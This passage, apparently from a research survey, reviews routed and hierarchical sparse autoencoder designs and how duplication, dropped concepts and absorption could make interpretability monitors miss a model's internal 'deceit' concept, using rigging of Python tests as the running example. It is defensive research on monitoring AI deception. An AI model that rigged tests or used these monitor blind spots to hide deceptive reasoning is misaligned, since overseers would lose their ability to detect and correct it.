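With $\lambda = 0.05$ and three dishonest cases for every honest one, this is about 0.15, whereas full absorption needs 1. The deceit latent would still fire on test-rigging at about 85 per cent of its usual strength. So a modest number of honest counterexamples can protect a general latent from absorption, at least while the dictionary has no spare latent for the combination.

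We can't determine from the latents alone which case applies. Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in GPT-2 small's dictionary, but an optimal dictionary would have none whether or not the model represents such pairs. To find out, researchers would need to compare the activations directly, without a dictionary, on labelled examples of both honest and dishonest hard-coding.

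## Measurements on routed dictionaries in language models

The threshold model predicts that a routed dictionary copies common concepts and drops rare ones that occur in many regions. Work on real language models has mostly tested whether common concepts are copied, beginning with the Switch SAE that Mudide and colleagues introduced in October 2024.

### The Switch SAE

The router is one linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns its scores into a probability $p_i(x)$ for each sub-dictionary $i$. The SAE opens only the most probable one, $i^*$, and computes

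$$\hat x = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

where each $E_i$ is a small TopK SAE. The factor $p_{i^*}(x)$ lets the router learn by gradient descent, which picking the largest score alone would not allow. It also penalises hesitation. If the router gives its first choice a probability of only 0.5, the same latents produce half the output they would produce under a confident router. Training therefore has a reason to make the boundaries between regions sharp.

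The loss is the squared error plus a load-balancing term,

$$\alpha\, d\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i ,$$

for $N$ sub-dictionaries and activations with $d$ coordinates. Here $f_i$ is the share of a batch that goes to sub-dictionary $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. The product $N\sum f_i P_i$ is 1 when the load is even and $N$ when one sub-dictionary takes everything with certainty.

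Mudide and colleagues trained their main SAEs on about 820 million tokens of web text, using activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small's residual stream. In one set of comparisons, each sub-dictionary had 24,576 latents, as many as the flat dictionary, so the computation per input was about equal. These Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than the flat TopK SAE. By the count used earlier, eight sub-dictionaries of this size offer only 3 more bits of choice than the flat dictionary, so the gain probably comes from fitting separate directions to each region.

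In the other set, the Switch SAE had 24,576 latents in total, divided into 16 to 128 parts. It consistently did somewhat worse than the flat TopK SAE. The gap shrank as the dictionaries grew, and Mudide and colleagues expect it to become hard to notice at large scale.

They also trained equal-width pairs elsewhere in the model, with eight sub-dictionaries and 64 active latents. The table gives the fraction of variance each SAE explained, and the last column compares the unexplained fractions.

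| Activations | Flat TopK | Switch | Extra unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | about 18% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 28% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | about 15% |

Relative to the error already present, routing harms reconstruction of the residual stream nearly as much as that of attention and MLP outputs, although rounding leaves the residual-stream figure anywhere between 9 and 29 per cent. Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing does little harm on the residual stream and much more on the other two, which is true of the absolute differences. Most of the variance in a residual stream is easy to explain, so an SAE can score 0.989 without representing the fine detail well, and anything as rare as deceit would be in the remaining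 hundredth.

### Duplicates in the Switch SAE

Mudide and colleagues suggested that the gap at equal width arises because no division of concepts into groups is perfect, so the sub-dictionaries have to learn some of the same latents. They counted latents as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.9. The flat TopK SAE had no duplicates by this test, while the share in the Switch SAEs was between 5 and 10 per cent. That share rose with the number of sub-dictionaries and fell with the number of active latents.

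The threshold model predicts this pattern for common concepts, but the scale is smaller here than in the worked example, where copies of 768 widespread concepts filled half the dictionary. Five to ten per cent of 24,576 latents is roughly 1,230 to 2,460. That would be 77 to 154 concepts if each had a copy in all 16 parts, or 614 to 1,229 if the copies came in pairs. The published count is consistent with either case. The difference matters for steering, because someone who has found one copy of a concept and wants to suppress it would have to find fifteen more in the first case and one more in the second.

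Mudide and colleagues also compared whole sub-dictionaries. For each latent in one sub-dictionary, they took the cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in another, then averaged. Random blocks of the flat SAE, compared the same way, scored about 0.2. Every pair among 16 sub-dictionaries scored higher, so all of them overlapped to some extent. One sub-dictionary had little in common with most others, and some pairs were very similar. The average doesn't distinguish between kinds of overlap. A score of 0.3 would arise if an eighth of the latents were exact copies and the rest were at the random level, or if every latent were slightly more similar to its nearest neighbour than at the random level.

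Duplicates probably don't explain most of the gap in reconstruction between Switch SAEs and flat ones. Mudide and colleagues estimate that duplicates take up to 10 per cent of the dictionary's capacity. Even on the generous assumption that error is inversely proportional to dictionary size, a tenth fewer latents would raise it by only 11 per cent. Duplication was also highest when few latents were active, yet the gap was smallest there.

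The lost combinations fit this trend better. By the rule given earlier, a partition into 16 parts removes about 28 bits of choice at $k = 8$ and 508 at $k = 128$. Copies that have drifted below a cosine of 0.9 and concepts that the sub-dictionaries have dropped may also contribute. Mudide and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results at low $k$, which is that the latents most useful for a given input tend to belong to the same group.

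An interpretability test also suggests copying. A language model described each of 1,000 random latents based on the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second model used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on new passages. For equal-width Switch SAEs, the predictions were right more often on passages where the latent fired and less often on random passages where it did not. Mudide and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards duplicates of frequent latents, which are easy to detect and prone to false positives.

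Routing could produce the same result more directly. Suppose a latent in one sub-dictionary represents past-tense verbs, and a random passage full of them goes to a different sub-dictionary. The second model correctly identifies the verbs and predicts that the latent will fire, but the latent stays silent because its sub-dictionary is closed, so the test records a false positive. If this happens often, the "false positives" are cases the latent missed, and they would roughly measure how much a monitor loses by watching only one copy. This would be easy to check by looking at where the router sent those passages.

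### Opening several sub-dictionaries

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, set out to remove the duplicates. Their Scale SAE opens two or more sub-dictionaries per input and selects the active latents jointly, so one open part may supply most of them and another none. It also rescales the encoder. If $\overline{W}$ is the average of the encoder weights in one sub-dictionary, the SAE uses

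$$\widehat W = \overline{W} + (1+\omega)\,(W - \overline{W}),$$

with a learned $\omega$ that always came out positive. This exaggerates the ways in which a latent differs from the others in its sub-dictionary. It doesn't let the encoder compute anything new, because ordinary training could reach the same $\widehat W$ by changing $W$ directly. Any benefit must come from making good weights easier to find.

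On the same layer of GPT-2 small, Scale SAEs with 24,576 latents had 37 to 43 per cent less squared error than the next-best design when 32 or more latents were active. The comparison favoured the Scale SAEs because Xu and colleagues matched the designs by computation, which left the flat dictionaries with only 768 latents for activations that have 768 coordinates. A dictionary of that size cannot represent more concepts than there are dimensions, which is what SAEs are meant to do. On biomedical questions, the Scale SAE's reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as those of the 768-latent flat TopK SAE, and no better when very few latents were active.

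Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE baseline also performed puzzlingly badly. It had 32 sub-dictionaries of 768 latents each, but failed to beat a flat dictionary of 768 in their tests. Mudide and colleagues trained the same design on the same layer and corpus and found it only slightly worse than a flat dictionary of 24,576. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy, but if at most 10 per cent of latents are duplicates, more than 22,000 distinct ones remain. It seems more likely that their baseline trained badly. They report that SAEs with one open sub-dictionary always had high error and unstable training, which may also have increased the baseline's redundancy.

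The abstract claims 99 per cent less redundancy than existing routed SAEs, using the same cosine threshold of 0.9. In the body of the paper, a heat map shows far fewer similar latents once two or more sub-dictionaries are open, but the paper quantifies only the reduction from rescaling, which cut the share of similar latents by over 50 per cent at 16 active latents. If the two effects multiply, opening more sub-dictionaries would have to remove about 98 per cent of the duplicates by itself to reach 99 per cent overall. Starting from the 5 to 10 per cent that Mudide and colleagues measured, a 99 per cent cut would leave 12 to 25 duplicated latents in the entire dictionary.

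In the threshold model, opening a second sub-dictionary would not greatly reduce the number of copies if the router chose pairs at random. The evenly spread concept worth 160, which had 16 copies with one sub-dictionary open, would still have 15, because even the fifteenth copy catches enough inputs to be worth storing. A large reduction requires a router that learns which sub-dictionaries to open together, for example by pairing a general one with a specialised one.

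In one example, Xu and colleagues examined the word "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges, with eight sub-dictionaries open. Four of the eight strongest latents came from a single sub-dictionary, and their labels were plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits. Xu and colleagues count this as imperfect specialisation. It is useful for anyone looking for general concepts, however, because a sub-dictionary that holds them for many inputs is close to the shared sub-dictionary described earlier. But this example covers only one word, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often that sub-dictionary opens.

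In the same example, two strong latents within another sub-dictionary both had the label "Apple/iOS". Routing can't have forced this duplication, because both latents are available whenever the router selects that sub-dictionary. The labels summarise only the five tokens that activated each latent most, so the two latents may differ in ways the labels miss.

Xu and colleagues' most useful result for monitoring comes from counting how many active latents each pair of verbs shared, in a set of 13,500 verbs. When the SAE opened only one sub-dictionary, most pairs shared none. They attribute this to redundancy, with similar words activating different copies of the same latents, although so little overlap would normally suggest a varied dictionary. In a related test on 1,500 past-tense verbs, the SAE that opened one sub-dictionary spread the verbs widely over its sub-dictionaries, while those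 that opened several concentrated them in a few. Past tense occurs in every kind of text, so this is about the closest that published work comes to tracking one widespread concept across a partitioned dictionary. However, the test shows only which sub-dictionaries the verbs activated, not whether each of those had a latent for past tense.

### Reusing the model's own router

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. From here on, "expert" means a part of the language model and "sub-dictionary" means a part of the SAE. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) describe a design called NR-SAE, which gives each expert its own sub-dictionary and uses the language model's existing router to select sub-dictionaries for each token.

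The NR-SAE was tested on one block of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 experts and uses eight per token. Each expert has its own sub-dictionary, which reconstructs that expert's output before the model sums the outputs. Each sub-dictionary has 512 latents, of which at most four are active per token. A token therefore has 4,096 of the 65,536 latents available and uses at most 32. After training on ten million tokens, the NR-SAE explained more variance than any of three controls.

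| Design | Sub-dictionaries | Stored latents | Available per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 128, one per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| Wide, by rank | 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| Narrow, by rank | 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled experts | 128 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

The two "by rank" controls assign each expert's output to a sub-dictionary by how heavily the router weighted it, regardless of which expert produced it, so the top-weighted expert's output always goes to the first sub-dictionary. The wide version stores as many latents as the NR-SAE, so storage can't explain the NR-SAE's lead. The narrow version has as many latents available per token as the NR-SAE, so the lead can't come just from having fewer candidates to search. The last control keeps the NR-SAE's layout but reshuffles which expert is paired with which sub-dictionary for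 every text sequence, so that no sub-dictionary can adapt to one expert.

The comparison with the wide control is the most informative. Specifying which of the control's latents are active takes about 379 bits. The NR-SAE needs about 251, plus at most 56 to identify the experts, so it explains more variance with roughly 72 fewer bits. A good partition can evidently make up for allowing fewer combinations of latents, at least early in training. The ten million training tokens are about 1 per cent of what Mudide and colleagues used, and Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that the wide control might improve with more training or its own settings.

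Part of the lead may come from geometry. Each expert computes its output from 704 hidden values, so its outputs occupy at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, and a sub-dictionary assigned to one expert doesn't have to cover the rest. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much of the gain this explains. They also had no control with a learned router, as in the Switch SAE, and no flat dictionary for the block's summed output. The experiment therefore shows that the model's own partition beats some arbitrary ones, but not whether it beats a learned partition or no partition at all.

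They did not count duplicates or test whether the latents are interpretable. The usual duplicate count might not work here anyway. If the experts' 704-dimensional output spaces were randomly oriented, the highest cosine between directions in two different spaces would be about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$, so no pair of latents from different experts could pass the 0.9 threshold. Under the same assumption, two experts' best approximations to the same deceit direction would have a cosine of only about 0.25. Real experts train together and may well share directions, but a count of zero in an NR-SAE would still be very weak evidence about whether several sub-dictionaries hold the same concept.

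### What pretrained experts specialise in

Whether an NR-SAE needs copies depends on how many experts take part in each concept. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*SAE Interprets MoE*, 2026) measured this with flat SAEs of about a million latents on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so they could divide each latent's activation exactly into contributions from individual experts. They define an expert as dominating a latent if it supplies at least a fifth of the latent's activation on average.

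Between 85 and 93 per cent of latents had one or two dominant experts. Most pairs of experts shared few latents or none, and the larger overlaps were between experts in related fields, such as Java and front-end web code. This suggests that most latents would need only one or two copies.

For a concept like deceit, the evidence is weaker. A million latents are mostly very specific, and sparsity may already have split the general concepts among them. If the flat dictionary has one latent for deceit in Java and another for deceit in web code, each will appear to belong to one expert even though deceit itself belongs to several. The remaining general latents are probably more common among those with no dominant expert, which made up 13.6 per cent of latents at layer 30, or about 143,000. The criterion for dominance is also easy to meet. At that layer, the largest contributor to an active latent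 supplied only 51 per cent of its activation on average. An NR-SAE would have to combine parts from several sub-dictionaries to represent a concept like deceit.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue against the view that each expert handles one coherent field. They used SAE latents to predict which tokens the router sends to each expert in two smaller mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, and sorted the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 most predictive latents fell into about 11 groups, compared with the 1 expected if each expert had a single field and the 16.6 expected from random assignment. One expert, for example, responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

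Zhuo and colleagues measured what an expert contributes, while Lasy and colleagues measured what causes a token to be routed to it. An expert may receive a mixed set of tokens but make most of its distinctive contribution on one kind. The number of experts may also matter, since gpt-oss-20b has 32 per layer and OLMoE has 64, and with fewer experts, each has to handle a wider range of tokens. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each latent to at most one expert, so their method can't show two experts sharing a latent, and whether experts hold copies remains an open question.

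Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give a third account in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describing experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. For 58 concepts in 12 models, they tested how well a classifier could detect each concept from a few neurons. Single neurons inside experts did better than single neurons in ordinary models, and often nearly as well as larger sets. But for each concept they picked the best expert and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent there. A neuron can pass this test perfectly even if a dozen other experts each have their own neuron for the same concept. The test measures how cleanly the chosen expert represents a concept, but anyone building a monitor also needs to know how often it would miss the concept in other experts.

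The descriptions of whole experts are less well supported. Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Lasy and colleagues applied the same method to a test set with 15 per cent positives, used a stricter judge, and got F1 scores of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, since always answering "active" would give 0.67 on the balanced sets and 0.26 on the other.

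Experts also write their outputs into the same coordinates, which can undo some of this clarity. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) scored how specifically a language model could describe each output coordinate of a feed-forward block. A standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268, and an ordinary model scored 0.375. This result is compatible with that of Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside the experts, before the outputs are summed. It suggests that an SAE placed before the sum, like the NR-SAE, receives more separable activations than one placed after it.

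### Limits of the cosine count

Nearly everything known about duplication in routed dictionaries comes from one test, which counts latents as duplicates when their decoder cosine similarity is above 0.9. This test misses copies that have adapted to their region, like the hedged deceit latents in the earlier example. The true duplication rate in the Switch SAE could therefore be well above 10 per cent, which is consistent with the raised average similarity between its sub-dictionaries.

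*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. It compares a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense one using a crosscoder, an SAE that describes two models at once, with one activation value per latent and a separate decoder direction for each model. Classifying latents by the relative length of their two directions gave 18,940 shared latents, 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the dense model. In many of the shared latents, the two directions had a cosine near zero, and in some they were exactly opposite. The two models were trained independently, so their coordinates needn't correspond, and a low cosine is less surprising here than inside one model. But these latents would fail a test based on directions, despite having identical activations.

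The test can also flag latents that aren't copies. Suppose the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have directions $u + 0.3c_1$ and $u + 0.3c_2$, where $u$ stands for days of the week and $u$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine is 0.92, yet they fire on different words and neither is redundant. In a flat dictionary, one could see this by comparing when the two latents fire. In a Switch SAE, latents in different sub-dictionaries never fire on the same input, so the comparison requires turning off the router and running every encoder on every input. Two latents with similar scores on the same passages are copies for monitoring, whatever the angle between their decoder directions, but those directions matter more for steering.

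Another weakness is counting every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than the others. In dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. If the Switch SAE mainly duplicates frequent latents, as Mudide and colleagues believe, the duplicates' share of all activation is larger than their 5 to 10 per cent share of the dictionary. Zhang and Wang's result also shows that redundancy isn't confined to routed designs, although Mudide and colleagues found no close duplicates in their flat SAE.

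### Load balancing as a cause of copies

Load balancing can split natural groups such as English prose, so it might create copies that a free router would avoid. Lasy and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. A small training batch contains text on only a few subjects, and the balancing term pushes the router to spread those tokens over all the experts. Tokens on one subject then go to different experts, and each expert has to represent whatever those tokens have in common. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether this forces experts to duplicate one another. Their figures make it doubtful that batches covered only a few subjects in OLMoE's training, since each batch had 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects.

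Mudide and colleagues came close to testing this for dictionaries. They trained Switch SAEs with 16 and 32 parts at eleven settings of the balancing weight $\alpha$, from 0.001 to 100. Reconstruction changed little and was best at $\alpha = 3$, which they used everywhere else. They did not report duplicates for these runs. Dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors can still contain different features, so the share of duplicates could differ a good deal between the weakest and the strongest balancing. If it rose with $\alpha$, a designer could reduce duplication by lowering $\alpha$, with almost no loss of accuracy.

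### Dropped concepts

The threshold model's other prediction, that routing drops rare and widespread concepts, remains untested. None of these studies counted the concepts that a flat dictionary represents but a routed one of the same size misses. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) provide a hint in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, where they trained tiny networks to store 20 features in six hidden dimensions. An undivided network represented ten features, while one divided into three experts with two dimensions each represented eight, with no interference between features in different experts. The paper calls the two numbers comparable, and the difference could be chance because it comes from one configuration. The features were also independent, so the experiment does not test what happens to a concept that occurs in every region.

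Explained variance can't show whether a dictionary has kept a rare concept. If a concept occurs on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 5 per cent of the variance when it does, dropping it lowers the explained variance by 0.0000005. A dictionary could lose a thousand such concepts before the third decimal place was likely to change. Zhang and Wang list completeness and non-redundancy as separate requirements for a dictionary, which is the right distinction for auditing, but their standard measure of completeness is reconstruction quality, which is just as insensitive to the loss of rare concepts.

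Counting dropped concepts directly would take more work but would not require a new kind of SAE. One could choose a concept with labelled examples, sort the examples by the sub-dictionary that the router opens, and look for the best latent in each. The concept has been copied if every one of these sub-dictionaries has a good latent for it, and partly dropped if only some do. A monitor would miss the examples routed to the sub-dictionaries without one. Running the same test on a flat dictionary of equal width and L0 would show how much of the loss routing causes. The test would also work for H-SAE, in which a parent latent rather than a router opens each sub-dictionary. For deceit, the labelled examples would have to include chat, code and several languages, because examples from one setting might go almost entirely to one sub-dictionary and make a partly dropped concept look intact.

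## Measurements on hierarchical dictionaries in language models

Researchers mostly evaluate hierarchical dictionaries with a spelling test. A latent for "starts with S" should fire on every token that starts with S. Because a token's first letter is unambiguous, it is clear when the latent fails to fire on a token it should.

### The first-letter test

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the test in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They showed a language model a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For each probe, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, which gave 26 first-letter latents per SAE. Most of the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came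 from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many tokens, and at high L0 they caught more tokens but also fired on more wrong ones. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs.

One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Switching it off hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

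In the earlier example of deceit and test-rigging, the fused latent was easy to spot because it had a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. Real absorbing latents represent many other things too, and a search for directions similar to the parent's could easily miss one with a cosine of 0.12.

Chanin and colleagues used the same letters to measure splitting. They fitted a classifier to the best single latent, then to the best two, and so on, and counted a split when an extra latent markedly raised F1. One SAE, for example, had one latent for words that start with lowercase "l" and another for words that start with uppercase "L". They don't consider this kind of split much of a problem, since both latents are easy to identify, but that is less reassuring for an auditor who doesn't know how many latents a concept is split into.

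Compared with a concept like deceit, first letters are close to the worst case for absorption in one respect, because "short" always starts with S. Hard-coded return values are sometimes honest, and such counterexamples protect a general latent for deceit. First letters are an easier case in another respect, because words that start with S are so common that most dictionaries have room for a general latent covering them. The test measures where that latent fails to fire. A concept as rare as deceit may have no general latent at all, which an absorption rate wouldn't show.

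Larger flat dictionaries don't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) used a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller SAE, so they carried new information, while others could only replace latents that behaved similarly. The earlier finding that only about a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represent new concepts comes from this paper. If a dictionary grows from 12,000 to 24,000 latents and keeps all its old content, 8,000 latents are new and the other 16,000 cover what 12,000 covered before.

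Leask also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. Many latents were combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary, so the extra latents in a large dictionary are often compounds of more basic ones.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of all its nested dictionaries. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of their sizes and $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

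$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat x_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

plus a small term against dead latents. Suppose the inner dictionary has the deceit direction $p$, and a latent for test-rigging, which contributes $p + c$, comes later. If the deceit latent fires on test-rigging, the inner reconstruction lacks only $c$ and its error is 1. If the deceit latent stays silent, the inner reconstruction lacks both parts and its error is 2. Absorption costs nothing in a flat dictionary, but here it adds 1 to the loss every time.

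Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions. In the flat SAE, parent latents stopped firing whenever one of their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them active. On the model trained on children's stories, a parent latent failed to fire on "Lily" in the flat dictionary of 1,000 latents, but this did not happen in a Matryoshka SAE of 25,000.

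On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less similar decoder directions than the other designs. They also did better at classifying text from a few latents and at concept erasure, which removes a few latents to delete one concept while leaving others intact. Their reconstruction was slightly worse. The other designs often got worse at such tasks as dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly stayed the same or improved.

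In a later comparison on the same model, *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported absorption of 12.7 per cent in a Matryoshka SAE and 51.4 per cent in flat SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE also explained slightly more variance (0.680 against 0.668). But it had 30,720 latents in one dictionary, while the flat baseline consisted of four separate dictionaries with at most 16,384 latents each.

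The nested loss protects a general latent only against absorption by latents in later groups. If parent and child are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and the loss discourages absorption no more than a flat dictionary's loss does. For rare concepts, parent and child may usually be in the same group. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports how many latents are active at each level of a four-level Matryoshka SAE on GPT-2 small.

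| Level | Latents in the level | Active per token | Average latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 1,536 | 20.68 | 1 token in 74 |
| Second | 3,072 | 4.71 | 1 in 650 |
| Third | 9,216 | 3.79 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Outermost | 10,752 | 2.82 | 1 in 3,800 |

The innermost level has 6 per cent of the latents and accounts for 65 per cent of the activity. A deceit latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would contribute little to the inner reconstructions, so it would probably end up in the outermost level with the latents for particular kinds of deceit, where it would not be protected from them.

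Bussmann and colleagues also describe a version that draws the nested sizes at random for each batch. A cut then sometimes falls between any two given latents, so every general latent gets some protection. In their synthetic test, the distribution of sizes favoured small dictionaries, so there would be few cuts deep in the list, where the rare concepts are.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that, despite the nesting, Matryoshka latents are still redundant and change between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling trained repeatedly on Gemma-2-2B to find a stable core. After each run, they scored the innermost latents by their effect on the model's next-token predictions, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the total score, froze those encoder directions and retrained everything else. Of the dictionary's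 roughly 65,000 latents, 197 were in the core after both of the last two runs.

These 197 latents improved several benchmark scores, but the method can't preserve rare concepts. It scores each latent by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the latent's effect over all sampled tokens. At the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens scores zero, however much it matters when it fires.

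### Gated dictionaries

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, which builds the hierarchy into the network. Its top level is a TopK SAE, and each latent there is a parent with its own sub-dictionary of child latents, 16 or 64 in the paper's tests. When a parent fires, the H-SAE uses exactly one of its children. For example, the parent supplies the direction for "dog" and the child adds what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Only the sub-dictionaries of active parents run, so the children add very little computation.

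Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion Gemma 2 2B activations from Wikipedia articles in several languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than flat TopK SAEs. Some of this gain comes from having more choices, since picking one of 16 children can add as many as 4 bits for each active parent, or 128 bits with 32 parents active.

One learned parent latent fires on English words such as "nuptials" and "betrothed", on "Shaadi", the Hindi word for marriage, and in the title of a Serbian television show about weddings. Its children include separate latents for marriage, engagement and divorce. Monitoring for deceit would ideally use the same arrangement, with one general latent across languages and more specific latents below it, but a single well-chosen example doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

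Gating prevents a child from absorbing its own parent, because the child can't fire unless the parent does. But the top level is still an ordinary flat dictionary, so if "deceit" and "test-rigging" both become parents, "test-rigging" can absorb "deceit". Only an extra penalty on the top level's own reconstruction error counteracts this, and Muchane and colleagues give that penalty a weight of just 0.1.

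The Tree SAE can have more than two levels in its hierarchy. Cao and colleagues tested it mainly on GPT-2 small. Each latent below the top level has one parent, which is either a latent in an earlier level or an imaginary root that is always active. The encoder computes all activations, then sets a child to zero if its parent is inactive. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the algorithm moves dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

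Earlier work had looked for parents by co-activation, assuming that if one latent nearly always fires when another does, it is probably the more general of the two. Cao and colleagues found two ways this fails. One latent fired on 20 per cent of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet the method identified it as the parent of most of the latents that had a recognisable meaning. The method also identified a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" as the parent of one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fired faintly on those words too.

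They therefore added a condition on directions. For each candidate pair they train a probe to detect when the child fires and treat its direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d^{*\top} d_c,\; d^{*\top} d_p\big),$$

so both latents have to contribute to the child's concept. The political latent fails because the time direction has little to do with it. In the full hierarchy measure, a pair passes if both latents are among the five in the dictionary closest to $d^*$. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in any other design, even when Cao and colleagues ignored the tree and picked the pairs by co-activation.

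Tree SAEs also roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than even flat TopK SAEs. In an earlier test on toy data, however, they had recovered a hierarchy faithfully.

The paper's limitations section reports many dead latents and attributes them to the rigid structure, while an appendix shows almost none once the algorithm reassigns dead children. This is probably because the appendix runs used the usual loss against dead latents at every level, whereas the main experiments used it only at the top, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues also moved all remaining dead latents to the root, where no gate constrains them.

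A gate also doesn't guarantee that the parent fires strongly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) list several requirements for a good hierarchy. One is that the parent fires whenever the child does, which a gate guarantees. Another is that parent and child grow stronger together. They call a failure of this second requirement soft absorption, because the parent fades gradually as the child gets stronger. They found that both hard and soft absorption damaged hierarchies in SAEs trained on images. The time latent that fired on "Republican" satisfied a gate even though it fired only faintly. A deceit latent could likewise fire at a tenth of its usual strength, enough to open the gate but not to trigger an alarm.

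### Concepts with two parents

"Short" belongs under both words that start with S and words about size, but in a tree it can have only one of these parents. The same goes for rigging a Python test, which is both a kind of deceit and a kind of Python code.

When a specific latent has two parent concepts but the tree records only one, the gate requires the recorded parent to be active, but training can still silence the other. Let $p$ be the direction for deceit, $q$ the one for Python and $c$ whatever is specific to rigged Python tests, so that the activation is $p + q + c$. With a latent for each direction, three latents are active. If the tree places the specific latent under deceit, training can change that latent's direction from $c$ to $q + c$ and silence the Python latent on these inputs. The reconstruction is still exact, only two latents are active, and the gate is satisfied because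 the deceit latent is on. If the specific latent is under Python instead, it can absorb deceit in the same way.

A tree can instead store the child twice, once under each parent, with the usual drawbacks of duplication. Nested dictionaries avoid this choice because they don't assign parents and their loss protects every general latent in an earlier group.

Shen and colleagues designed the AG-SAE (adaptive graph SAE) to let a latent have several parents. It starts from separately trained dictionaries, four in their main experiment, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents each. For every latent, it compares sets of up to three parents, including the empty set. The chosen set must predict the child's contribution better than any of its subsets and any other set of the same size, and the child must still improve the reconstruction when its parents are active. Training then adjusts the dictionaries to fit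 the resulting graph, and the procedure repeats until the dictionaries and graph stabilize.

A synthetic test had 24 features: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. The AG-SAE recovered all the parent sets. The Tree SAE got two of the eight single parents right and none of the pairs, since a tree allows each feature only one parent. The flat SAE also matched all 24 features, which suggests that only the parent links were hard to recover in this test. The test counted a match at a cosine similarity of 0.80, whereas Plascencia had required 0.95.

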